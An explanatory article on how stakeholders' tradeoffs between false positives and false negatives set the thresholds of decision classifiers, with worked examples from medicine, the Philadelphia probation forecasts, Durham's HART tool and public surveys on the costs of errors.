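# Eliciting stakeholder tradeoffs to set the objective of a decision classifier

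## What a decision classifier optimises and why error costs must be supplied

A decision classifier is a model whose yes-or-no output triggers or guides an action on a person or case. Hospitals use such models to decide who needs intensive care, courts to sort defendants by risk of reoffending, banks to screen loan applicants, and card companies to stop suspicious payments. All of these models make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a case the model wrongly flags, such as a defendant held in jail who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a case the model should have flagged but did not, such as a sick patient sent home.

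Developers can usually get fewer false positives by accepting more false negatives, and vice versa. The number of false positives worth accepting to prevent one false negative depends on how much harm each does. The training data doesn't include this information, so somebody has to supply the figure. In practice, developers mostly assume it, often without noticing. The alternative is elicitation, which is any procedure that turns stakeholders' answers or choices into numbers for the classifier's objective. Stakeholders are the people who run, pay for or use the system, and those whose cases it sorts.

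### Two classifiers and a missing number

In most decision classifiers, a model gives each case a score, ideally the probability that the case is positive (for example, that the patient has the disease or the defendant will reoffend). Software then flags every case whose score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer cases, so there are fewer false positives and more false negatives.

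The usual summary of the result is a confusion matrix, a table that counts the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Here are the matrices for classifiers A and B on the same 1,000 people, 200 of whom are positive.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 150 | 180 |
| False negatives | 50 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 |
| True negatives | 750 | 600 |

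The totals of 200 positives and 800 negatives don't depend on the model, so the number of true positives determines the number of false negatives, and the number of true negatives determines the number of false positives. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) uses this to represent every classifier as a point in a plane.

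Whether A or B is better depends on the cost ratio r, which is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. If one false positive costs 1 unit, A's errors cost 50r + 50 and B's cost 20r + 200. These totals are equal at r = 5. A is better when r is below 5, and B is better when it is above 5. Moving from A to B avoids 30 false negatives but adds 150 false positives, or five for each false negative avoided.

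A larger test set would make the eight counts more precise but would not help determine r. Published figures don't settle it either. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of the ratio from 2.6 to more than 15. A has the lower cost at a ratio of 2.6 (180, against 252 for B), but B has the lower cost at 15 (500, against 800 for A).

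Comparing two classifiers doesn't require r if one makes fewer errors of both kinds, because that one is better at any ratio. It also doesn't require r when the number of flagged cases is fixed. If an office will investigate exactly 100 cases, each extra true positive among them means one fewer false positive and one fewer false negative. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that under a known quota, ranking classifiers by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive. But whoever chooses the quota is also trading misses against false alarms.

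### From a cost matrix to a threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the canonical account of this in machine learning. It starts from a cost matrix, a table giving the loss or gain for each cell of the confusion matrix. The rule is to choose, for each case, the prediction with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to act as if a case were positive when it is probably negative. In Elkan's example, a card company refuses a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

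The threshold follows in two lines. Let correct decisions cost nothing, let a false positive cost c_FP and a false negative c_FN, and take a case that is positive with probability p. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

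A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of one half, a ratio of 5 gives one sixth, and a ratio of 15 gives one sixteenth, or about 6 per cent. In the example above, if A and B apply different thresholds to the same score, B flags 180 people whom A does not, and 30 of them, one in six, are positive. Flagging them is worthwhile exactly when r exceeds 5, which matches the threshold of one sixth for a ratio of 5.

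Correct decisions often carry a cost too, since a patient whom the model rightly flags still has to go through the treatment. In that case c_FP becomes the cost of a false positive minus that of a true negative, and c_FN becomes the cost of a false negative minus that of a true positive. The formula otherwise stays the same. Elkan concluded that a two-by-two cost matrix has only one degree of freedom for decision-making, meaning that its four entries affect decisions only through a single number. This requires each kind of error to cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If that fails for just one kind of error, the best policy is to flag everybody or nobody.

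Eliciting one number is enough only if the error costs are the same in every case. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the threshold for blocking a large purchase should be lower than for a small one. Costs also depend on who bears them. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) treats costs to the decision-maker separately from costs to the people it decides about, and notes that rejecting a qualified loan applicant does more harm when the applicant has few other options.

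It is easy to fill in the cost matrix incorrectly. A widely used dataset of German loan applicants comes with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to approving a customer who defaults, 1 to rejecting a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan objected that rejecting an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whatever the applicant would have done, so both entries for rejection must be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the lost loan. This error does not change the decision threshold. With 0 for any rejection, a gain of 1 for a repaid loan and a loss of 5 for a default, the bank should still reject anyone whose chance of default exceeds one sixth. But the error does make comparisons of total cost wrong. The bank is 8 units better off with four approved customers who repay than with one customer for each of the four entries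 in the matrix, yet the difference is only 6 under the published costs.

Cost ratios are also easy to misread because sources differ in which error they put in the numerator and which outcome they call positive. *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*, a help page for Google's model-inspection software, the What-If Tool, divides the cost of a false positive by that of a false negative, so a setting of 2 there is a cost ratio of one half here. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses a lending example in which repayment is the positive outcome, and supposes that a false positive costs six times what a true positive earns. If a bank's model instead flags likely defaulters, lending to a defaulter is a false negative, and the same supposition gives a cost ratio of 6.

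The formula also requires p to be a real probability. A score is calibrated if, among the cases that receive a score of 0.3, 30 per cent turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that calibration alone does not make a score useful, since a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. They add that a decision at a single threshold needs calibration only around that threshold. If the condition becomes rarer, the probabilities need recomputing, but the threshold stays the same because the error costs determine it.

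### Accuracy is a cost ratio of 1

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right, which is 90 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B. Both kinds of error lower accuracy by the same amount, so maximising accuracy means adopting a cost ratio of 1 and therefore a threshold of one half. In sentencing, this would treat a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

Many researchers weight both kinds of error equally by evaluating classifiers on accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how researchers evaluated binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric, at over 50 per cent, both at ICML, a large general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. Software defaults also favour equal weighting. The What-If Tool starts with a cost ratio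 of 1.0, and the widely used Python library scikit-learn uses a probability threshold of 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal".

Some metrics average over many cost ratios, but each has a built-in weighting of those ratios. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, equals the expected cost of errors averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1, with the decision-maker using the best threshold each time. Log loss, the usual training objective, is a similar average that gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls such weightings pathological, since log loss rewards good performance where one kind of error has almost no cost and a trivial policy would be good enough.

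Averaging therefore replaces an assumption about one cost ratio with an assumption about all of them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues develop a more sensible compromise, which averages only over the range that people in the field find plausible, such as thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent (cost ratios from 19 down to 4). A range is easier to agree on than a single value, but this one still includes the cost ratio of 5, where the ranking of A and B reverses.

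### When the errors fall on different groups

So far an error has cost the same whoever suffers it. A fairness metric compares a classifier's outcomes or errors across groups (or across similar individuals), and stakeholders may want one in the objective too. Four of them come up constantly:

- Equal selection rates: the classifier flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false positive rates: among people who are in fact negative, it wrongly flags the same share of each group.
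- Equal false negative rates: among people who are in fact positive, it misses the same share of each group.
- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance in every group, and so on for every score.

These generally conflict when the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that is positive). The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

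Both were right about the data. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the share of flagged people who are really positive. Chouldechova showed that within any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Florida data, the reoffending rate was 51 per cent among black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Redesigning the score cannot remove this constraint. With these reoffending rates, the groups can have equal false positive rates only if their PPVs or false negative rates differ.

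Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and have the same average across groups, among both positives and negatives, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Requiring these conditions to hold only approximately helps little, because the data must then be close to one of those two cases.

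Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates and calibration. A classifier with the same error rates in both groups flags a share p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR of each group, where p is the group's base rate. If p differs, those shares can match only when positives and negatives are equally likely to be flagged, which amounts to random selection. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that the two criteria require either equal base rates or random selection. Calibrated scores average to the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive these conflicts together and trace the debate to the testing literature of the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model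 as fair, since whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion fails.

The impossibility results leave a gap because they constrain a single output, and a classifier has two, the score and the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) therefore requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates only in the decisions made from them. Another option is to give each group its own threshold. In a worked example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers the threshold of the low-rate group to 0.30, which raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, equal to the other group's. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a cost ratio of about 2.3. Separate thresholds imply separate cost ratios, so somebody would have to defend the claim that a missed case matters more, relative to a false alarm,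 in one group than in the other.

Which metric to keep depends on the action. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain, and calibration for a score that a physician reads. In a lending example on the German data, Gupta and colleagues found that a lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility if fairness meant doing the best for the worst-off group, but less than 75 per cent if it meant no gap between groups. Choosing the metric is a value judgement, like setting the cost ratio, and Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, proposes eliciting it in the same way, from ethicists or other relevant decision-makers.

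### Asking people to compare

The direct approach is to ask a doctor how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless treatment, but Hiranandani notes that people are often inaccurate when they have to give absolute values. Much of the field therefore relies on pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. If a doctor prefers classifier A to classifier B, and has answered without error, her ratio is below 5. Another pair with a different crossover point would narrow the range further.

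She may not answer without error. The standard way to allow for that is a random utility model, which Train (2009), in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, sets out as a sum: the value of an option to a person is a part V that the researcher models plus a part the researcher treats as random. The person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing B over A is given by the logistic formula

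P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_B − V_A)/s)),

where s is the size of the random part. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed noise gives a close relative, named after Thurstone and Mosteller. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical tool, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

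Let V be minus the total cost of a classifier's errors, and let s be 100 of the units used earlier. For a doctor whose ratio r is 10, the total cost of B is 150 units lower than that of A, and she picks B 82 per cent of the time. If her ratio is 6, the gap is 30 units and she picks B only 57 per cent of the time. Random error matters most when the options are close. Repeating one question cannot separate r from s, because 57 per cent could come from a careful person with a ratio just above 5 or a careless one with a much higher ratio. Analysts therefore need several different pairs, and they typically fit both r and s with logistic regression.

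The fit can be misleading because the logistic formula requires each option to have a single value, and no such values can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that when preferences don't have the assumed structure, it is unclear whether the fitted model recovers them.

The elicited number might describe a preference that the person already holds. Hiranandani and colleagues, for example, write of a doctor's "innate" metric, which the right questions uncover. On this view, elicitation measures that preference, inconsistent answers are noise, and more questions bring the estimate closer to the true value.

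The cost ratio might instead be a preference revealed by conduct. A judge who releases everyone below a 10 per cent risk and detains everyone above it acts as if the ratio were 9, whatever she would say in an interview. A crowded jail, a statute, or a poor sense of what a 10 per cent risk looks like could lead to the same conduct, and the calculated ratio would still be 9.

The person may also have had no ratio in mind and formed one while answering, which would help explain why people change their answers to the same question. Then there was no earlier value to recover, and the wording, examples and order of the questions helped produce the answer. The regression produces an r under any of these readings. Suppose a nurse's answers imply a ratio of 4 in March and 9 in June. An analyst who thinks the nurse held one preference all along will pool the answers and get something in between, while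 one who thinks the nurse formed each on the spot has to ask how the two questionnaires differed, because the March answer selects classifier A and the June answer selects B.

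## Asking officials and clinicians for the cost ratio

The oldest way to learn a cost ratio is to ask the people in charge for it. Doctors worked out how to do this in the 1970s, long before hospitals had machine learning classifiers. Criminologists later asked the heads of a Philadelphia probation department the same question, and built a similar tool with a police force in northern England.

### The treatment threshold

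In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The doctor needs to know the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, B, and the harm of treating one who doesn't, C. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above C / (B + C), which is the threshold formula given earlier with B/C as the cost ratio.

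B and C depend partly on evidence, such as the share of patients who die in surgery, and partly on judgement, such as how much pain is worth bearing to avoid a small risk of death.

Pauker and Kassirer extended the idea in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) to a doctor who can also order a test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise test and act on the result. Suppose B is 9 and C is 1, and the test detects 90 per cent of sick patients, gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy ones, and itself does harm of 0.1. The lower threshold is then 2.4 per cent and the upper one 44 per cent, whereas the single threshold without the test would be 10 per cent. A cost ratio therefore belongs to a particular action, so the one a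 doctor states for ordering a scan doesn't also cover operating.

### One clinician's answer

Few doctors think in terms of the cost ratio B/C, so analysts ask about something countable, such as "How many unneeded biopsies would you accept to find one cancer?" If a urologist answers nine, she values finding one cancer as much as avoiding nine unneeded biopsies, so her cost ratio is 9 and her probability threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

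The ratio depends on whether the clinician counts all biopsies or only the unneeded ones. If she had said that she would do ten biopsies to find one cancer, nine of them would be unneeded and the ratio would still be 9. If she meant ten unneeded biopsies, the ratio would be 10 and the threshold 9.1 per cent. Confusing the two changes the threshold more when the numbers are small. Three biopsies in total give a threshold of 33 per cent, while three unneeded biopsies give 25 per cent.

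The question has to be about patients who all have the same risk, because the average over everyone a clinic flags can be within her limit of nine unneeded biopsies per cancer even when one group exceeds it. Suppose a clinic biopsies 100 men with a 30 per cent risk of cancer and 200 men with a 5 per cent risk. It finds 40 cancers and does 260 unneeded biopsies, or 6.5 for each cancer, which is within her limit. But the 200 low-risk men account for 10 of the cancers and 190 of the unneeded biopsies, or 19 for each cancer, so by her own answer the clinic shouldn't biopsy them.

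### Net benefit and decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the threshold into a way of scoring models in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). For n patients and a threshold t, the score is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio. At the urologist's threshold of 10 per cent, the weight is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Here are the results for classifiers A and B from the earlier example, multiplied by 1,000 to give net true positives per 1,000 people. Flagging nobody always scores 0.

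| Threshold | Cost ratio | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 147 | 169 | 158 |
| 10% | 9 | 144 | 158 | 111 |
| 20% | 4 | 138 | 130 | 0 |

At 10 per cent, choosing B over A is as good as finding 13 more true positives per 1,000 people with no extra false positives. At 5 per cent, A is worse than flagging everyone, even though A is 90 per cent accurate.

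A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. A and B have fixed outputs, so only the weight changes along their curves. For a model that outputs probabilities, the analyst also recounts the true and false positives at each threshold. The plot makes elicitation easier because a clinician who can't name a single figure can give a range of reasonable thresholds instead. If she says 5 to 10 per cent, B has the higher net benefit throughout, and she has nothing more to decide. If she says 5 to 20 per cent, the curves cross inside her range, and somebody has to question her further.

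Some recent work still sets the cost ratio without asking officials or clinicians. Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, propose penalizing a model more for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it. In their made-up cancer example, the penalty for underestimates is five times as large. They justify the direction by noting that a patient with a falsely low score may put off treatment, but they assume the factor of five. That factor nearly doubles the model's measured cost, from 0.0675 to 0.1275.

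Their subject is still relevant to elicited thresholds. They cite evidence that QRISK-3, a risk score for cardiovascular disease, overestimates the risk of patients in England. If patients who score 10 per cent have an actual risk of 8 per cent, a doctor who applies her 10 per cent threshold to the score is acting on a cost ratio of 11.5 instead of the 9 she stated.

### Philadelphia asks for ten to one

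In the 2000s, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, with 150 to 200 assigned to each officer in its ordinary units. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of them would commit murder, so that it could supervise those people more closely and give them more services. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) defined the outcome as a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years.

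The researchers asked the department's officials how bad each error would be. The officials thought missing a future murderer would be very bad. A false positive troubled them much less, since it mostly meant spending money on services that might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they broadly agreed on a cost ratio of 10.

The model was a random forest of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether the person is under 23, and ends in a yes or a no. The majority of trees decides the forecast. Each tree learns from its own random sample of past cases. Only 322 of the 30,000 training cases had led to a murder or attempted murder charge, so a model that never predicted a charge would have been right 99 per cent of the time. To build in the cost ratio, the researchers sampled the charged and uncharged cases separately,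 making charged cases much more common in the trees' data than in Philadelphia. They adjusted the two sample sizes by trial and error until the forest made about ten false positives for each false negative.

On 33,190 cases kept aside for testing, the forest flagged 147 of the 345 people who went on to face a charge, or 43 per cent. It also flagged 2,193 people who did not, about 15 for each correct forecast. Berk and colleagues tried other ratios too, and none between 7 and 12 changed the results enough for the officials to express misgivings. The officials therefore had a rough range in mind more than a single ratio, and that range corresponds to thresholds from 12.5 down to 7.7 per cent.

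### Counting errors instead of costing them

Ten false positives per false negative is a ratio of counts, which can be far from the cost ratio. Classifier B makes 200 false positives and 20 false negatives, a ratio of ten to one, yet it is a better choice than A for anyone whose cost ratio is above 5. When the ratio of counts equals the cost ratio, the false positives cost as much in total as the false negatives, but the classifier with the lowest total cost need not have that property.

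In Philadelphia the difference was large enough to matter. If each false negative counts as 10 units and each false positive as 1, the forest's errors on the test cases total 10 × 198 + 2,193 = 4,173 units. Flagging nobody would have given a total of 10 × 345 = 3,450, so by the officials' ratio the department would have been better off without the forecasts. Flagging this group reduces the total only if the ratio is above 2,193/147, or about 15.

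Perhaps a missed murder did matter that much to the officials, who found the forecasts promising. But the calculation favours the model, because it assumes that flagging a future murderer prevents the murder. Berk and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether the extra services would prevent any murders, and proposed a randomised trial to find out.

### How 10 became 2.6

The department next wanted forecasts for everyone who started probation, with a wider definition of danger. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the three random forests that the department used from 2009. Barnes and Hyatt say that the department never used the murder model on incoming cases, although Berk and colleagues describe a special unit that was already receiving the people that model flagged. The new models sorted people into three groups. High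 risk meant a forecast of at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. Moderate risk meant that only lesser offences were forecast, and low risk meant that none were.

The department's leaders again said 10 when asked for the cost ratio for high-risk forecasts. If this was a separate answer from the first, they gave the same figure for missing a robber as for missing a murderer. A model built with that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise. The leaders then spent weeks reviewing caseloads and staffing, and concluded they could handle about 15 per cent of cases as high risk. After several rebuilds of the model, the final ratio was 2.6.

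That figure is again a ratio of counts. On the data used to build it, the third model made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives. Once the department had capped the size of the high-risk group, its values had little influence on the ratio. The number of false positives minus the number of false negatives always equals the number of people flagged minus the number of actual serious offenders, here 18,812 − 11,580 = 7,232. With both of those totals fixed, the ratio depends only on how many serious offenders the model catches, which was 7,112. A better model that caught 9,000 would have made 9,812 false positives and 2,580 false negatives, raising the "cost ratio" to 3.8 even if nobody's values had changed.

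The cap also affected the definition of a serious crime. The leaders insisted on more false positives than false negatives, which requires flagging more people than actually offend. With at most 15 per cent flagged, fewer than 15 per cent could count as serious offenders. Barnes and Hyatt explain that a five-year forecast would have broken this limit, and that including burglary and simple assault would have required a shorter forecast, a lower ratio or both.

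Staffing is arguably a legitimate part of the cost, because when officers are scarce, each person supervised unnecessarily takes time from somebody else. The department's leaders may not have appreciated this until they saw the caseload. But a ratio that includes staffing goes out of date with the next budget. The share of cases in the high-risk group rose from 12 per cent under the first model to 14.9 per cent under the third, which Barnes and Hyatt attribute to the department's growing comfort with larger caseloads. If staff numbers are the real constraint, the department could have flagged the riskiest 15 per cent without asking for a ratio.

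The error rates were worse on new data. The third model identified 61 per cent of serious offenders in the data used to build it but only 35 per cent in a separate set of cases from 2001. The leaders had decided the balance of errors using the first set.

### Durham's tool for arrested suspects

Geoffrey Barnes later built a similar model with Durham Constabulary, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It was a random forest of 509 trees that used 34 facts about an arrested person, and its three risk groups had almost the same definitions as Philadelphia's. Custody officers could consult it when deciding what to do with a suspect. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution. A suspect could therefore lose that chance because of a false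 positive.

Durham police set the balance of errors for HART, their custody forecasting model. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, writes that the organisation decides the cost ratios, and Barnes said in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the builders had worked "in consultation with the Durham police". Urwin, who was the force's head of criminal justice, tested HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. For high-risk forecasts, there were 2.8 false positives per false negative in the 2008–2012 data used to build the model and 2.2 in the 2013 data. Urwin lists both figures as cost ratios, but the ratio fell because serious offending had changed and the model was less accurate on new cases, not because anyone in Durham had decided that missing a dangerous suspect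 mattered less.

HART identified 73 per cent of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence in the original data, and 53 per cent in 2013. Only 34 per cent of its high-risk forecasts were correct. The force preferred to cite HART's 98 per cent accuracy at avoiding the most dangerous error. That figure is the share of people with a low-risk forecast who did not commit a serious offence. It excludes serious offenders with a moderate forecast, who made up 87 per cent of those HART missed.

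The officers seem to have weighed the errors differently from their force. In a trial in late 2016, they made their own forecasts for 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6 per cent of the suspects as high risk, compared with HART's 15 per cent, and agreed with only one in ten of its high-risk forecasts. They may have worried less about missing someone dangerous or more about wrongly labelling someone high risk, or they may have thought that fewer suspects were dangerous.

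Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because it took too many resources to maintain, as Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. In the pilot, 53.8 per cent of HART's forecasts were correct, compared with 52.2 per cent of the officers'. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports how many people HART had assessed by the time Durham stopped using it.

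### Who had the authority to answer

In both places, the respondents ran the agency and mainly considered how errors would affect it. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive as an unwarranted use of the department's resources. They leave out the time and freedom a person loses to closer supervision. A false negative could seriously damage the department. Berk and colleagues note that murders dominate public discussion of crime and largely determine how people judge the department. Its leaders had good reason to state a high ratio even if they considered only their own institution.

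People may also use a stated ratio for decisions that the person who gave it did not have in mind. Philadelphia's judges asked for the murder forecasts to help them decide on bail. The officials had given a ratio of 10 on the understanding that someone wrongly flagged would get extra services, but in a bail hearing that person may go to jail. A judge who used the same forecasts would adopt a ratio that nobody had stated for bail decisions.

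The question was not entirely clear either. With three risk groups, there are six possible errors. Barnes and Hyatt compare missing a serious offender with closely supervising somebody who commits no serious offence. In explaining the question to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, Hyatt described the person supervised needlessly as "actually a low-risk probationer". Only the first description includes people who go on to commit burglary. In Durham's 2013 data, more than four fifths of the high-risk false positives did commit a lesser offence, so an official who pictured people who committed no offence would have been thinking of a small minority of that group.

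The best defence of stated ratios is that other people can inspect them. Judges and probation officers who rely on their own judgement also trade misses against false alarms, but they don't publish the rate. Berk and colleagues argue that the democratic virtue of a statistical forecast is that it is "transparent and debatable". In their own paper, for example, anyone can use the ratio of 10 and the published error counts to work out that flagging nobody would have given a lower weighted total of errors.

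Inspection, however, requires the original answer and the full confusion matrix, because summaries can mislead. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that HART's high-risk forecasts were accurate 88 per cent of the time. In Urwin's tables, 88 per cent is the share of suspects forecast as high risk who committed any new offence, however minor. The checklist that Oswald and colleagues drew up for police forces would help. It includes questions about whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives, and why its tool takes a cautious approach to misses, but the force still answers them on behalf of the people it arrests.

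## Measuring the public's tradeoffs with surveys

No official is entitled to state a cost ratio for a whole population, as a police chief can for a police force, so researchers estimate it by surveying a sample of people. The simplest surveys ask which error is worse, or how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. Others ask people to weigh the two harms as if either could happen to them. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between programmes described to them, and researchers calculate the ratio from their choices.

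### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat a verdict as a classifier's output, with guilt as the positive outcome, a wrongful conviction is a false positive and a wrongful acquittal is a false negative. Blackstone's statement then implies that a false negative is at most one tenth as bad as a false positive, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or 91 per cent.

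*Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents consider false convictions and false acquittals equally serious. The sample included over 10,000 people across several national surveys, according to Criminal Legal News' *Aversion to Error*. Taken literally, their answer is a cost ratio of 1, and a jury that applied it would convict anyone who was more likely guilty than not.

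It may be wrong to take survey answers literally. Surveys often ask only which error is worse, as in the representative German sample analysed in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023). Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad, although their thresholds for conviction would be 67 and 99 per cent. "Equally bad" also attracts people who haven't thought about the question, and the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* acknowledges that people often gravitate towards a middle option. The answers do predict behaviour, however. In the same team's earlier research, mock jurors who rated the errors as equal, or false acquittals as worse, were more likely to convict.

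Some medical researchers have asked people to state the tradeoff as a number. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which Schwartz and colleagues asked American women how many false positive mammograms they would accept for each life saved. Of these women, 63 per cent thought 500 or more was reasonable, and 37 per cent would accept 10,000. The median is therefore at least 500, but the mean depends mostly on the highest number that the 37 per cent would accept.

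### A day in jail or a burglary

Blackstone's ratio applies to convictions, not to decisions about whom to detain before trial. American courts may detain a defendant if the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh the two. In 2022 the law professors Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure this balance in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They asked people how long a stay in jail would be as bad for them as being burgled. They also asked people to choose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled.

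The questions are about harm to the respondent because people may care less about harm to a stranger under arrest. Stevenson and Mayson compare this approach to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance," the idea that fair principles are those a rational person would choose without knowing their own place in society.

The median respondent said that one day in jail is as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The results were very consistent across race, gender and class, and people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers. But individuals within each group can still differ widely. Stevenson and Mayson describe other studies with the same method as finding a surprising aversion to confinement among "a sizable portion of respondents" rather than all of them.

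These answers imply a very strict rule, because jail harms everyone who is detained, including people who would have committed a crime. Let a month in jail cost M and an aggravated assault cost A. Detaining someone for a month costs M for certain, while releasing them costs A with probability p. Detention is worthwhile only if

p × A ≥ M.

For the median respondent, A equals M, so p must be 1. A false negative in the cost matrix then costs no more than a true positive. This is one of the cases where Elkan's formula fails, and the best policy is to flag nobody. The median respondent thinks a robbery is only as bad as three days in jail, so a month in jail to prevent one robbery would not be justified even if the robbery were certain.

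Courts seem to use a very different ratio. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which 2.5 per cent of defendants in the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. Jailing 40 of them for a month would prevent about one such offence, so a court that did this would be treating the offence as at least 40 times as bad as a month in jail. Rearrests miss some crimes, but even if the true number of offences were twice as high, the ratio would still be 20. Almost 500,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day, though some are there because they can't afford bail or might flee. Stevenson and Mayson think the gap most likely exists because the system gives less weight to the well-being of detainees than to that of potential victims.

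A respondent could prefer being burgled to spending a day in jail and still, without contradicting herself, want the court to detain a stranger, if she thinks an accused person's suffering counts for less. Stevenson and Mayson answer that the presumption of innocence rules out this discount, though they admit the intuition behind it is strong, particularly if the defendant has credibly threatened someone. Their survey deliberately excludes the discount, so it estimates how bad the two harms are to the people who suffer them, but not which detention policy the public would support.

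### Dividing two coefficients

In a discrete choice experiment nobody has to name an exchange rate. Respondents see two or more options described by the same attributes, such as the number of deaths and the number of false positives, and pick one. They do this several times with different numbers. The researchers then fit a random utility model, in which the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes:

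V = β_FP × (false positives) + β_FN × (false negatives) + other attributes.

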